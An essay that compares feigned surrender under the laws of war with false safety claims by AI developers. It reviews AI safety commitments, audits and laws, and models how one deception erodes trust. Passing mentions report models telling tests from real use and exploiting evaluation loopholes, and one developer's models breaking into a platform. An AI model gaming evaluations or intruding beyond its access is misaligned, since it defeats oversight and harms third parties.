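# Feigned surrender and false AI safety claims: does one deceiver damage trust for everyone?

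## Two systems that depend on believed signals

A soldier who sees a white flag over an enemy trench has to decide whether to leave cover. If the men under the flag mean to give up, walking forward ends the fight without more deaths. If they are feigning surrender, pretending to give up in order to attack whoever comes to accept, walking forward may get the soldier and several comrades killed. The soldier usually has only seconds to choose and no way to find out which is true. This choice between accepting a surrender that may be false and refusing one that may be real is the captor's dilemma.

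The laws of war forbid feigned surrender, partly because it makes later surrenders harder to trust. Troops who have lost friends to a false white flag may fire on the next one, even if it is honest. Companies that build the most capable AI systems also ask outsiders to rely on signals that are hard to check. They publish safety rules, report test results and promise to hold back dangerous models. If one company's claims turn out to be false, regulators and the public might stop believing the others, and their shared testing and disclosure arrangements might lose their value. The question is whether that happens, and how much soldiers' experience helps to predict it.

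### Surrender and quarter

Surrender on the battlefield is an exchange in which one side stops fighting and the other stops trying to kill it. Sparing an enemy who surrenders is traditionally called giving quarter. Giving no quarter means killing people who could be taken prisoner, and international law bans both doing this and announcing it in advance.

*The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) shows that the ban on refusing quarter is fairly recent. Surrendering soldiers had no protection under Greek custom, and Roman commanders could do what they liked with them. Medieval knights owed quarter to one another, but not to common soldiers, non-Christians or the defenders of a city taken by storm. The United States banned the refusal of quarter in the Lieber Code, its 1863 instructions to the Union army. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the first Additional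 Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 contained similar bans. The modern rule protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Buchan proposes three conditions for a surrender to count in law. The person must do something that clearly shows an end to fighting, the enemy must reasonably be able to notice it in the circumstances, and the person must submit without conditions. The second condition causes much of the trouble in practice. *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a passage on this from a 1992 US Defense Department report to Congress. The department argued that a surrender needs both an offer and an opponent who is able to accept it, and that soldiers cannot easily send or receive such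 an offer in the middle of a hard fight. Its example was the breach of the Iraqi front line in 1991, when the US 1st Infantry Division used plough blades to fill in the trenches. Many Iraqis surrendered in time, but others died in their positions. The department wrote that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that the enemy will not see or recognise the surrender, or cannot halt the assault quickly enough.

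Both sides nevertheless gain when surrender works. Buchan argues that without a guarantee of safety, nobody would have a reason to lay down arms and battles would become fights to the death. The winners would suffer too, because they would have to take every position by force. The Coalition acted on this reasoning in the Gulf War. Before its ground offensive, it ran a large campaign to persuade Iraqi soldiers to surrender, with the stated aim of reducing casualties on both sides. In leaflets, it promised not to attack soldiers who abandoned their vehicles. Hundreds of Iraqis became prisoners during the breach, and American losses were very light. The department was defending its own conduct in that report, and speed and armour must also explain much of the low toll. Still, the leaflets show that the Coalition wanted its promise to be believed. They also show that surrender requires trust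 on both sides, since the captor must believe the surrender is real and the person surrendering must believe they will be spared.

Protective signals make the exchange quicker. These are signs, such as a white flag or a red cross, that oblige the other side to hold fire. According to *Misuse of established indicators*, a legal guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the white flag strictly announces a wish to negotiate, although soldiers have long used it to surrender as well. Any other use is unlawful, even if it falls short of perfidy, a more serious offence. These rules exist to preserve trust in the signs. A white flag is easy to make (a shirt on a rifle will do), so its value depends entirely on the enemy's readiness to believe it.

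### What AI developers promise, and who checks

A safety signal is any commitment, test result or statement by which a developer tells outsiders that it handles its models safely. Since 2023, governments have brought the larger developers into a series of shared arrangements for giving these signals. The arrangements differ considerably in whether outsiders can check a company's claims.

The first was a list of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from several companies in 2023. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish reports on each significant new model, including the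 safety tests they had run. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant the commitments to last until binding rules on the same matters came into force. No outside body was responsible for verifying or enforcing them, so each company in effect reported on itself.

Sixteen companies made stronger written commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. They promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. These commitments were voluntary too. The companies would define the thresholds, with input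 from governments "as appropriate", and nobody outside the companies had the authority to rule that a model had crossed one. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On that view, the public does the checking, using whatever the companies publish.

Some developers had frameworks before Seoul, including OpenAI, which adopted its own in 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025. It adds that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Where no law applies, each developer can rewrite its own framework and judges its own compliance.

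Outside testers supply a partial check. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR examine some models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers mostly grant this access by choice. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft had set the window at 90 days and met resistance from industry. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

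The European Union has attached a voluntary code to a binding law. Its AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers those companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. A developer that does not sign has to prove compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter alone, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list. The Commission, a public authority, checks compliance. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026.

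California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals most directly with false claims. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), meaning those with annual revenue of $500 million or more, to publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties are now in section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The section also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making one about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that a developer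 made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 is therefore binding, but it gives nobody the routine job of verifying what developers publish. Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The law also protects employees who report wrongdoing, and their reports could give the Attorney General evidence. Lawmakers had considered a stronger bill. Amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked California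 to go beyond reporting and require monitoring of models during development, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Outside auditors came back into the picture with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the last of which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

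- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) described it as industry self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026)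 points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord assigns no public body to check the result, though Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

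Several developers form a shared verification regime when they submit their safety claims to testing, audit or disclosure on common terms. Taking part costs money and exposes a company to criticism, so developers need something in return, and part of that is trust. The European Commission tells companies that signing its code will bring them less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust than proving compliance another way. Like a white flag, taking part is a signal that leads people who believe it to treat the sender better than they otherwise would.

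### The strong claim and its five premises

Feigned surrender is a form of perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to trust a protection given by the laws of war, with the intent to betray that trust. Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, wrote in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (*Military Law Review*, 2014) that even a single instance of perfidy "can permanently compromise the possibility of humanitarian exchange ...". He treats the law of war as a medium of exchange between people who are trying to kill one another, and thinks it needs a minimum of trust to function at all.

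In support, he points to how harshly earlier societies responded to treachery. Early military codes prescribed death for treacherous correspondence with the enemy, and medieval custom allowed endless blood feuds to avenge knights killed by treachery. This is good evidence that people feared treachery, but weaker evidence that trust failed to return afterwards. The claim also combines three ideas that could be true or false separately: that one incident is enough, that the damage lasts, and that it extends to humanitarian dealings in general. A milder version, in which a few incidents make surrender more dangerous for some months, would still matter a great deal to a soldier who sees a white flag.

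Watts was writing about armies. To reach AI developers from there takes an argument with five premises.

1. **Receivers must act on signals they cannot check in time.** The soldier cannot search the trench before deciding whether to approach it. A regulator or a customer often has to decide about a new model before anyone outside the company can confirm what the company has said about it.
2. **One exposed false signal makes receivers discount the same signal from others.** The word "exposed" matters, since a lie that nobody discovers changes nobody's beliefs.
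3. **Honest senders then lose a benefit.** A soldier who really wants to give up draws fire. A developer that really ran its safety tests meets the same suspicion as one that did not.
4. **Honest signalling therefore declines.** Soldiers fight on because the flag no longer protects them, and developers put less into tests and disclosures that no longer earn them anything.
5. **AI safety signals work in this way.** The people who rely on frameworks, test results and audits respond to an exposed deception much as troops respond to a false surrender.

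Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 for white flags and still reject premise 5. The argument also depends heavily on premise 2, because the harm spreads only if receivers judge each developer partly by what the others have done. If receivers blame only the company that lied, only that company is harmed, and the honest ones keep their benefit or even gain from the contrast. If all five premises hold, a developer that knowingly gives false or misleading safety signals weakens the shared verification regime for every company in it, including the honest ones.

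## Which deceptions count as perfidy

Most deception in war is lawful. Armies may camouflage their tanks, build dummy airfields and send radio messages to units that do not exist. Perfidy covers a small group of tricks that exploit the enemy's willingness to obey the laws of war. The main text is Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol, which forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. It lists four examples: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, feigning wounds or sickness, feigning civilian status, and feigning protected status by using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral country.

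### The elements of Article 37

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal reference page, breaks the offence into four conditions. An act has to meet all of them:

1. The deceiver invites the enemy's confidence.
2. That confidence concerns a protection under the laws of war.
3. The deceiver intends to betray it.
4. The enemy dies, suffers injury or, on the broader view, falls captive as a result.

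Soldiers who raise a false white flag make the enemy believe it has to spare them. Soldiers who accept a surrender and then shoot the people who gave themselves up have made those people believe they were safe. Kosuke Onishi's *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (2023) treats both as perfidy, because Article 37 applies whether the enemy is led to expect protection or to believe it must give it.

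The protection must come from the laws of war, so breaching a moral duty to tell the truth is not enough. In 1972 the ICRC proposed a broader ban on unlawful acts that betray an enemy's confidence. According to Onishi, several states found this too vague, and the negotiators tied the offence to legal protections. This leaves the status of some deceptions in doubt, such as broadcasting a false claim that the two sides have agreed an armistice. The US Air Force officers' manual *International Law The Conduct of Armed Conflict and Air Operations* (1976) describes such a broadcast as treacherous. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, explains that the American view also covers breaches of moral obligation. The answer is less clear under Article 37, because the negotiators did not want the offence to cover every local agreement between enemies.

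Intent separates perfidy from mere concealment. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, gives the example of soldiers who fight out of uniform. They may lose the privileges of prisoners of war, but they commit perfidy only if they meant to exploit the enemy's respect for civilians.

Whether feigning death is perfidy also depends on intent. A soldier who plays dead in order to shoot the enemy from behind commits perfidy. Onishi finds in the negotiating records that the drafters wanted to keep it lawful for soldiers to play dead only to survive until the enemy has passed. According to the US Air Force manual, a wounded soldier may call for medical aid while planning to go straight back to fighting, presumably because the wound is real and the soldier has feigned nothing.

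Finally, the deception has to harm a person. Troops who use a false ambulance to reach an empty fuel depot and blow it up do not breach Article 37, although they do break the rules on the red cross. The harm must also follow closely from the deception. Corn cites a well-known commentary on the Protocol by Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who discuss a deadly ambush that began with a feigned injury some time earlier and thought the link too remote for perfidy.

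### Ruses and misused flags

Article 37 also confirms that ruses of war are lawful. A ruse misleads the enemy without abusing any protection that the laws of war provide. The legal scholar Robert Kolb, whom Onishi quotes, says that perfidy deceives the enemy about the law, while a ruse deceives the enemy about a fact.

A ruse can be lawful even if it exploits an enemy's loyalty. According to the US Air Force, two friendly aircraft may stage a fight to lure in an enemy pilot who thinks a comrade needs help. The laws of war don't oblige the pilot to come. A ruse can also be unlawful because it endangers bystanders. An air force may set out false landing lights beside dangerous ground if only enemy military aircraft will respond to them, but not if civil aircraft are likely to.

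Misusing a protective signal is a separate offence from perfidy, and it is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. A commander who raises a white flag to gain time for a retreat commits it, as does an army that carries ammunition in a vehicle marked with a red cross. The two offences often overlap, and the ICRC lists improper use of the red cross as an example of perfidy. Onishi stresses that the emblem only makes visible a protection that medical staff have even without it.

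The rules on enemy uniforms are looser. In December 1944, German commandos under Otto Skorzeny put on American uniforms to get behind US lines and seize bridges. After the war, the Allies tried Skorzeny and nine of his men, and the court acquitted them all. Jackson reports in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* that the trial produced no evidence of anyone killed by Germans fighting in those uniforms. US Army rules at the time allowed soldiers to wear enemy uniforms as a ruse if they took them off before opening fire. An American who lets a disguised German pass has mistaken him for a fellow American, and that mistake doesn't involve the laws of war.

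### Two cases near the line

On 29 January 1991, Iraqi tanks entered the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets turned backwards, and swung their guns forward only when the fighting began. Some journalists suspected perfidy. In its report on the Gulf War, which appears in the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law*, the US Defense Department said this was not perfidy because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender. The department accepted that the manoeuvre may have caused some confusion, because Coalition ground troops were to fire only on a clear sign of hostility. It did say that a white-flag ambush in the same battle was perfidy.

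The turret case shows that whether a deception counts as perfidy can depend on a shared understanding of the signal. If the Coalition had told Iraqi crews beforehand to surrender by reversing their turrets, the same manoeuvre would very probably have been perfidy, since the crews would have used an agreed signal to claim protection. Without such an understanding, the Coalition troops were only guessing what the turrets meant.

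The second case is a story from the First World War, in which British or Canadian soldiers threw tins of meat into the German trenches. When the Germans ate the meat and called out for more, the soldiers threw a live grenade. In the Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026), Davit Khachatryan warns that the story may be apocryphal. He judges the trick lawful under both the 1907 and the 1977 rules, because the Germans relied on experience rather than on any legal guarantee that the tins were harmless. He also gives the opposing view that the Allies had built up an expectation of safety so deliberately that betraying it came close to perfidy.

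The difference in consequences supports his conclusion. Germans who survived the grenade would have distrusted later tins of meat and lost some food, but soldiers who distrust the next white flag may kill someone who is trying to surrender.

### The official reasons for the ban

Governments themselves cite harm to later, honest surrenders as one reason to ban perfidy. In its Gulf War report, the US Defense Department warned that perfidy may lead to the injury or death of enemy troops who are genuinely trying to surrender or carrying out humanitarian duties, and that it could escalate a war or make peace harder to restore. The US Air Force argued in 1976 that the ban strengthens the trust combatants should have in the law, and that perfidy makes a war degenerate into savagery.

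Many of the Geneva rules work only if soldiers are willing to apply them. During the negotiations in the 1970s, Ireland's delegation argued that this willingness depends on each side's trust in the other's honesty. Onishi quotes the delegation's conclusion that anything that weakened that willingness was "particularly wicked".

American military lawyers often use a shorter formula. *Treachery and Perfidy* gives a version in which perfidy "degrades the protections and mutual restraints developed in the interest of all Parties". The text explains that soldiers find it hard to respect protected people once experience makes them suspect that the enemy is abusing protection.

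The earliest source the course text gives for this passage is paragraph 50 of the Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare, but the credit may apply only to the rule and not to the wording. The course text also discusses the 1977 Protocol, so the Army must have written the text after that. The Air Force's 1976 chapter on perfidy cites the field manual several times but contains no such wording. The passage makes a claim about how soldiers behave, and the course text gives no cases to support it.

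### Has the treaty made the offence too narrow?

Watts agrees that perfidy threatens trust, so he thinks the modern definition protects too little. Soldiers once understood the ban as a broad principle of honourable fighting. In his view, states have since turned it into a technical formula "better suited to legal advisors and tribunals than to combatants". He distinguishes three categories of perfidy. Onishi's definitions of them are below, with examples of how they would apply to particular tricks.

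| Category | What it requires | Legal position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple perfidy | Abuse of a legal protection, with nobody killed, injured or captured | Article 37 does not forbid it, but the rules on flags and emblems may | Soldiers raise their hands, open fire and miss |
| Prohibited perfidy | The same abuse, with an enemy killed, injured or captured | A breach of Article 37 | Soldiers raise their hands, open fire and kill |
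| Grave perfidy | Death or serious injury through misuse of a protective emblem | A "grave breach", for which states must prosecute or extradite | Soldiers open fire from under a false red cross and kill |

Raised hands are not an emblem, so under this scheme even a feigned surrender that kills several people may not count as a grave breach.

According to Onishi, Watts believes that the older Hague Regulations did not require a death or injury, and that the 1977 Protocol introduced this condition. This is debatable, because the regulations already banned killing or wounding "treacherously". But they separately banned improper use of a flag of truce, whether or not anyone was hurt.

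States also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capturing an enemy. Article 37 includes capture, and the ICRC holds that customary law does too, so the ban would bind even countries that never joined the Protocol. The US Defense Department takes the narrower view that perfidy used only to capture an enemy may be lawful, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is closer to the American position because it covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture, according to the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service.

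On the narrower view, troops who raised a white flag to draw out a patrol and capture it would be misusing the flag but not committing perfidy. The captured soldiers' comrades would still have good reason to doubt the next white flag.

Corn wants the law to punish attempted perfidy. In one of his examples, a soldier disguised as a civilian gets close to the enemy and tries to shoot, but the rifle jams. Nobody dies, so the soldier has not committed perfidy. A soldier who counts as a prisoner of war also cannot be prosecuted for attempted murder under ordinary criminal law. Any superior who ordered the attack escapes liability as well.

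Corn's main argument is that a soldier who survives such an attack by luck is just as likely to doubt the next civilian as one who saw a comrade die. If he is right, most of the damage to trust comes from discovering the deception, and a law that applies only when there are casualties misses much of the harm. His claim is plausible, but he supports it with another legal scholar's argument, not a study of how soldiers react to near misses.

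His proposal would need little new law. The ICC's statute already punishes a person who takes a "substantial step" towards one of its crimes and fails for reasons beyond their control. Corn would apply this to perfidy only if the accused feigned protection immediately before an attack, or shortly before one while the enemy was watching, and the facts supported only one rational explanation. A soldier who called off the attack because the enemy proved too strong would still be guilty, but one who sincerely changed their mind would not. Feigned surrender would be among the easier cases to prove, since someone who raises their hands and then opens fire leaves little doubt about their intent.

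Corn would also let a court consider whether the accused's organisation routinely used perfidy, reasoning that a common practice makes it more likely that the accused had the same intent. Other people's conduct would then count against the accused. A soldier who sees a white flag may draw the same inference with only seconds to check it, whereas a court has time to weigh it against the rest of the evidence.

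There is a reasonable case for keeping the offence narrow. Watts concedes that the modern definition may help courts enforce the ban. Judges can establish a death much more easily than dishonourable behaviour, and soldiers need to know in advance which tricks are lawful. A broad ban could also catch people who only want to stay alive, such as a soldier who plays dead. Corn acknowledges a similar problem with a downed pilot who carries a hidden pistol while trying to avoid capture.

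The narrow definition has led to little enforcement so far. Corn notes that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perfidy. The definition's main practical benefit may be that it gives soldiers a clearer idea of what they are allowed to do.

### What the victims may do in return

Soldiers may shoot back at enemies who fake a surrender and then open fire, because the attackers have committed a hostile act and lost their protection. It is harder to say how the soldiers must treat the next enemy who raises a white flag.

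An older law, the Lieber Code of 1863, described the abuse of protective flags as an act of bad faith that "may be good cause for refusing to respect such flags". A commander deceived by one false flag could therefore claim a legal reason to ignore honest ones.

Under modern law, whether a person who surrenders is protected depends on that person's own conduct. They remain protected even if their comrades carried out an ambush the week before.

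States must respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances", and the US Air Force manual explains that these duties do not formally depend on the enemy's keeping them. A serious breach by one country usually allows others to suspend a treaty, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Soldiers who abuse the white flag can be punished, but their perfidy therefore gives the enemy no right to refuse quarter to the rest of their side.

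The victims can still publicise the deception, demand compensation and prosecute those responsible. In some cases they can also carry out a reprisal, an otherwise illegal act meant to make the enemy obey the law again. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a reprisal must be timely and proportionate, and must follow an attempt at a milder response. American policy reserves the decision for the highest levels of command. Nobody may take reprisals against prisoners of war.

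The rules let soldiers protect themselves while accepting a surrender. A patrol can stay behind cover and make the enemy come forward unarmed, as long as it does not shoot people who are clearly surrendering. But the US Air Force did not expect legal duty alone to make armies follow the law. Its manual describes reciprocity, each side's readiness to keep the rules because the other does, as "a critical factor in actual observance" of the law.

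## How one false signal lowers the value of true ones

A soldier who has survived a false surrender still has a legal duty to accept the next real one. In practice, whether the soldier accepts it depends a good deal on how likely another trick seems and how much harm falling for it would do. A simple calculation shows how these two factors combine, and why the same trick can change one soldier's behaviour but not another's.

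### The captor's threshold

Suppose a captor loses 10 units by accepting a false surrender, gains 1 by accepting a real one, and gets zero by refusing. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of loss to gain matters. If one surrender in eleven is false, a captor who accepts all eleven gains 10 from the real ones and loses 10 on the false one, for a net gain of zero. The captor should therefore accept only while the chance that a surrender is false is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

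In general, the threshold is the gain from accepting a true surrender divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from accepting a false one. It falls quickly as the loss grows. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%. If 10% of surrenders are false, a captor who thinks only of personal risk will therefore refuse them all, even though nine out of ten are sincere. This calculation covers only the captor's self-interest, and the law forbids such refusals.

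The historian Niall Ferguson named the captor's dilemma in a 2004 article. *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing*, by the economists Brian Dollery and Craig Parsons (2007), sets out his reasons for and against taking prisoners. Prisoners can provide information and labour and serve as hostages, and their example may encourage their comrades to surrender. But the surrender may be a bluff, and escorting prisoners to the rear is dangerous and takes soldiers away from the front.

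Ferguson's main point is that the person who steps forward to accept a surrender is the one most likely to die if it is a bluff, while most of the benefits of taking prisoners go to the army. Suppose a real surrender is worth 1 to the captor and another 3 to everyone else on the same side. The army as a whole then benefits from accepting surrenders as long as the chance of a trick is below 4/14, or about 29%. When that chance is between 9% and 29%, self-interested captors will refuse surrenders their army would want them to accept.

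Soldiers who refuse to accept surrenders also harm their own army later. In a lecture that The Independent published as *You don't win wars just by killing people*, Ferguson argued that killing prisoners prolonged enemy resistance. An army can bring its soldiers' interests closer to its own by rewarding them for taking prisoners. Ferguson said American troops in the Pacific had to be offered extra leave and ice cream to take Japanese prisoners alive.

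Dollery and Parsons find these incentives plausible but object to Ferguson's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players face the same choice. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither betrayed than if both did. In battle, one soldier chooses whether to surrender or fight on, and his potential captor chooses whether to accept the surrender or kill him. A single table of payoffs cannot represent this situation, because the two may swap roles in the next battle and what they do in one battle can change what each stands to gain in later ones.

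They accept that the comparison roughly fits the result, since captors on both sides who follow their own interests may kill more prisoners than is good for either army. But they point out that other situations, such as overfishing, can end in a similar way. Each boat keeps its own catch, but every boat suffers when the fish run out. Captors who shoot prisoners likewise avoid a personal risk, but their whole army then faces an enemy that holds out longer.

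The comparison with overfishing also fits feigned surrender. The deceiver gains a local advantage but uses up trust that comrades will need when they want to surrender. How much trust one trick uses up depends on what the captors already believe.

### Why one event can be enough

Two captors might both expect 1% of surrenders to be false. One has long experience and holds this belief with the weight of 100 past cases, while the other is new to the front and holds it with the weight of only 10.

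Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where *a* counts the false surrenders behind the belief and *b* counts the real ones. The counts can be fractions and need not be events that anyone saw, because they measure how firmly the captor holds the belief. The first captor's belief is Beta(1, 99), or 1 false surrender in 100, and the second's is Beta(0.1, 9.9), or 0.1 in 10.

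Both captors now see one false surrender. Each adds 1 to the count of false cases and 1 to the total.

| | Experienced captor | Inexperienced captor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of false surrenders before | 1/100, or 1% | 0.1/10, or 1% |
| Expected share after one false surrender | 2/101, or about 2% | 1.1/11, or 10% |
| Decision, with a threshold of 9.1% | Accepts | Refuses |
| False surrenders in a row before refusing | 9 | 1 |

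Both captors have reasoned correctly. The second has so little evidence that one event should change the belief a lot. If the true rate is still 1%, the second captor has been unlucky, and so have the honest soldiers who surrender next.

A captor's long experience does not always protect them. If the harm from a false surrender is 50 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1.96%. The experienced captor now expects 1.98% of surrenders to be false, just above the threshold, and therefore also refuses.

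This example leaves out anger, grief and discipline, which all affect what soldiers do. It also assumes that the captors know exactly what they could lose or gain. It still shows that a single deception can end cooperation, even between calm people who reason well, if they know little or have a lot to lose.

### The refusal trap

The inexperienced captor is only slightly above the threshold. Seeing one real surrender would lower the expected share of false ones to 9.2%, and seeing a second would lower it to 8.5%, low enough for the captor to start accepting surrenders again. But a captor who shoots at every white flag never finds out which ones were real. The count stays at 1.1 false cases in 11, so the captor still expects 10% of surrenders to be false, even if every later one is honest.

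Captors are therefore more likely to learn that they trust too much than that they trust too little. A captor who is too trusting soon gets tricked and, if he survives, learns from it, but one who is too suspicious gets no such correction.

The trap can also change who surrenders. James Morrow, a political scientist who uses game theory to study the laws of war, points out in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001) that rumours about the treatment of prisoners spread rapidly through armies. He describes how soldiers who expect bad treatment fight on in hopeless positions, which makes the other side less willing to spare those who eventually give up.

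Suppose that 1,000 soldiers would normally raise a white flag, 10 of them falsely. If fear keeps nine in ten of the honest ones from trying, 99 real surrenders remain alongside the 10 false ones. The false share has risen from 1% to 9.2% without any additional false surrenders. This is just above the captor's threshold, so distrust that began as bad luck is now accurate. The example assumes that deceivers are harder to deter than honest soldiers, which will not hold for long if captors refuse everyone, because deceivers then have no reason to try.

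Distrust can sustain itself even without revenge. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft book, Morrow imagines soldiers from two armies meeting in random pairs. Each decides whether to honour or break a rule without knowing what the other will do. They never meet again, so neither can punish the other.

A companion chapter, *Modeling Minutia* (2009), gives the formal version. If both soldiers honour the rule, each gets 0, and if both break it, each gets −1. A soldier who breaks it alone gets a gain minus his personal reluctance to break it, which varies from soldier to soldier. His victim suffers a loss, which Morrow calls vulnerability. If being the only victim is worse than both soldiers breaking the rule, a soldier who expects the other to break it has a reason to break it too, in self-defence.

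With a gain of 0.1 and a victim's payoff of −1.2, Morrow's formula gives three possible levels of violation: 13%, 77% and 100%. Each can sustain itself because soldiers who expect that level will together produce it. At the lowest level, 10% of soldiers break the rule because they are tempted, and another 3% because they are afraid. The middle level is a tipping point. If soldiers expect slightly more than 77%, fear drives the rate up towards 100%, and if they expect slightly less, it falls towards 13%. With a victim's payoff of −1.5, the only possible level is 100%.

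One trick would rarely be enough to move a whole army's expectations from 13% to above 77%. But in the model, an army that has reached the worst level may stay there after its soldiers have forgotten what started it, because all of them would need, at about the same time, a reason to expect better behaviour from the enemy.

A single captor can resume learning more easily. Comrades who still accept surrenders can supply the missing evidence by reporting what happened. Precautions also help. If making the enemy come forward unarmed halves the harm of a false surrender, from 10 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. The inexperienced captor then accepts the next surrender and learns from the result.

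### Telling senders apart

So far, the captors have treated all surrenders alike. Suppose the inexperienced captor faces two enemy units with different badges and holds a separate belief about each. After the first unit feigns surrender, the captor expects 10% of that unit's surrenders to be false, but still only 1% of the second unit's. The captor then refuses surrenders from the first unit and keeps accepting them from the second, so only the first unit loses the captor's trust.

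The captor might treat the trick as evidence about the second unit too. If the captor counts it as half a case of false surrender by that unit, they expect 5.7% of the unit's surrenders to be false and still accept them. But if the harm from a false surrender is 20 instead of 10, the threshold is 4.8%, and the captor refuses the honest unit as well. How far the damage spreads depends on how similar the captor thinks the two units are and how much harm a mistake would do.

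Soldiers under fire rarely have time to tell a real surrender from a false one. When a German killed a Canadian captain during an apparent surrender at Courcelette in 1916, the captain's men left nobody in the trench alive, according to Legion Magazine's *Take no prisoners*.

Outside combat, people usually have partial information about whom they are dealing with. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, studies this situation and treats a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' individual reputations. The group's reputation matters when outsiders can see some, but not all, of what each member has done. They would have no use for it if they could see everything, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they could see nothing.

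An earlier version of the paper, Tirole (1993), describes an economy in which each worker meets a new employer in every round. The employer can offer a valuable task, which goes badly wrong if the worker cheats, or a safer one that is worth less. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat when it benefits them. Employers sometimes discover that a worker has cheated before, but they do not know how long the worker has been in the economy.

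Widespread honesty and widespread cheating can each sustain themselves. When most workers are honest, employers trust anyone whose record appears clean, so opportunists behave honestly to protect their records. When cheating is common, employers distrust even workers with clean records, so opportunists gain nothing by keeping theirs clean.

Tirole then asks what happens if cheating becomes extremely profitable for a single round. He uses symbols, but this example uses illustrative numbers. 50% of workers are honest, 2% are habitual cheats and 48% are opportunists. Each round, one worker in ten leaves and a similar mix of newcomers replaces them. Employers discover a cheat's past half the time and, like the captor, offer the valuable task only if the chance of cheating is below 1/11.

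Before the shock, the opportunists behave well, and about 1% of workers with apparently clean records cheat. During the shock, every opportunist cheats. With cheating now on their records, they have less reason to stop, and they continue after the temptation has gone. In the next round, about 29% of the workers who look clean are cheats, and employers stop trusting them. Even if every newcomer were honest from then on, that share would not fall below 1/11 until the twelfth round, when enough of the old opportunists would have left.

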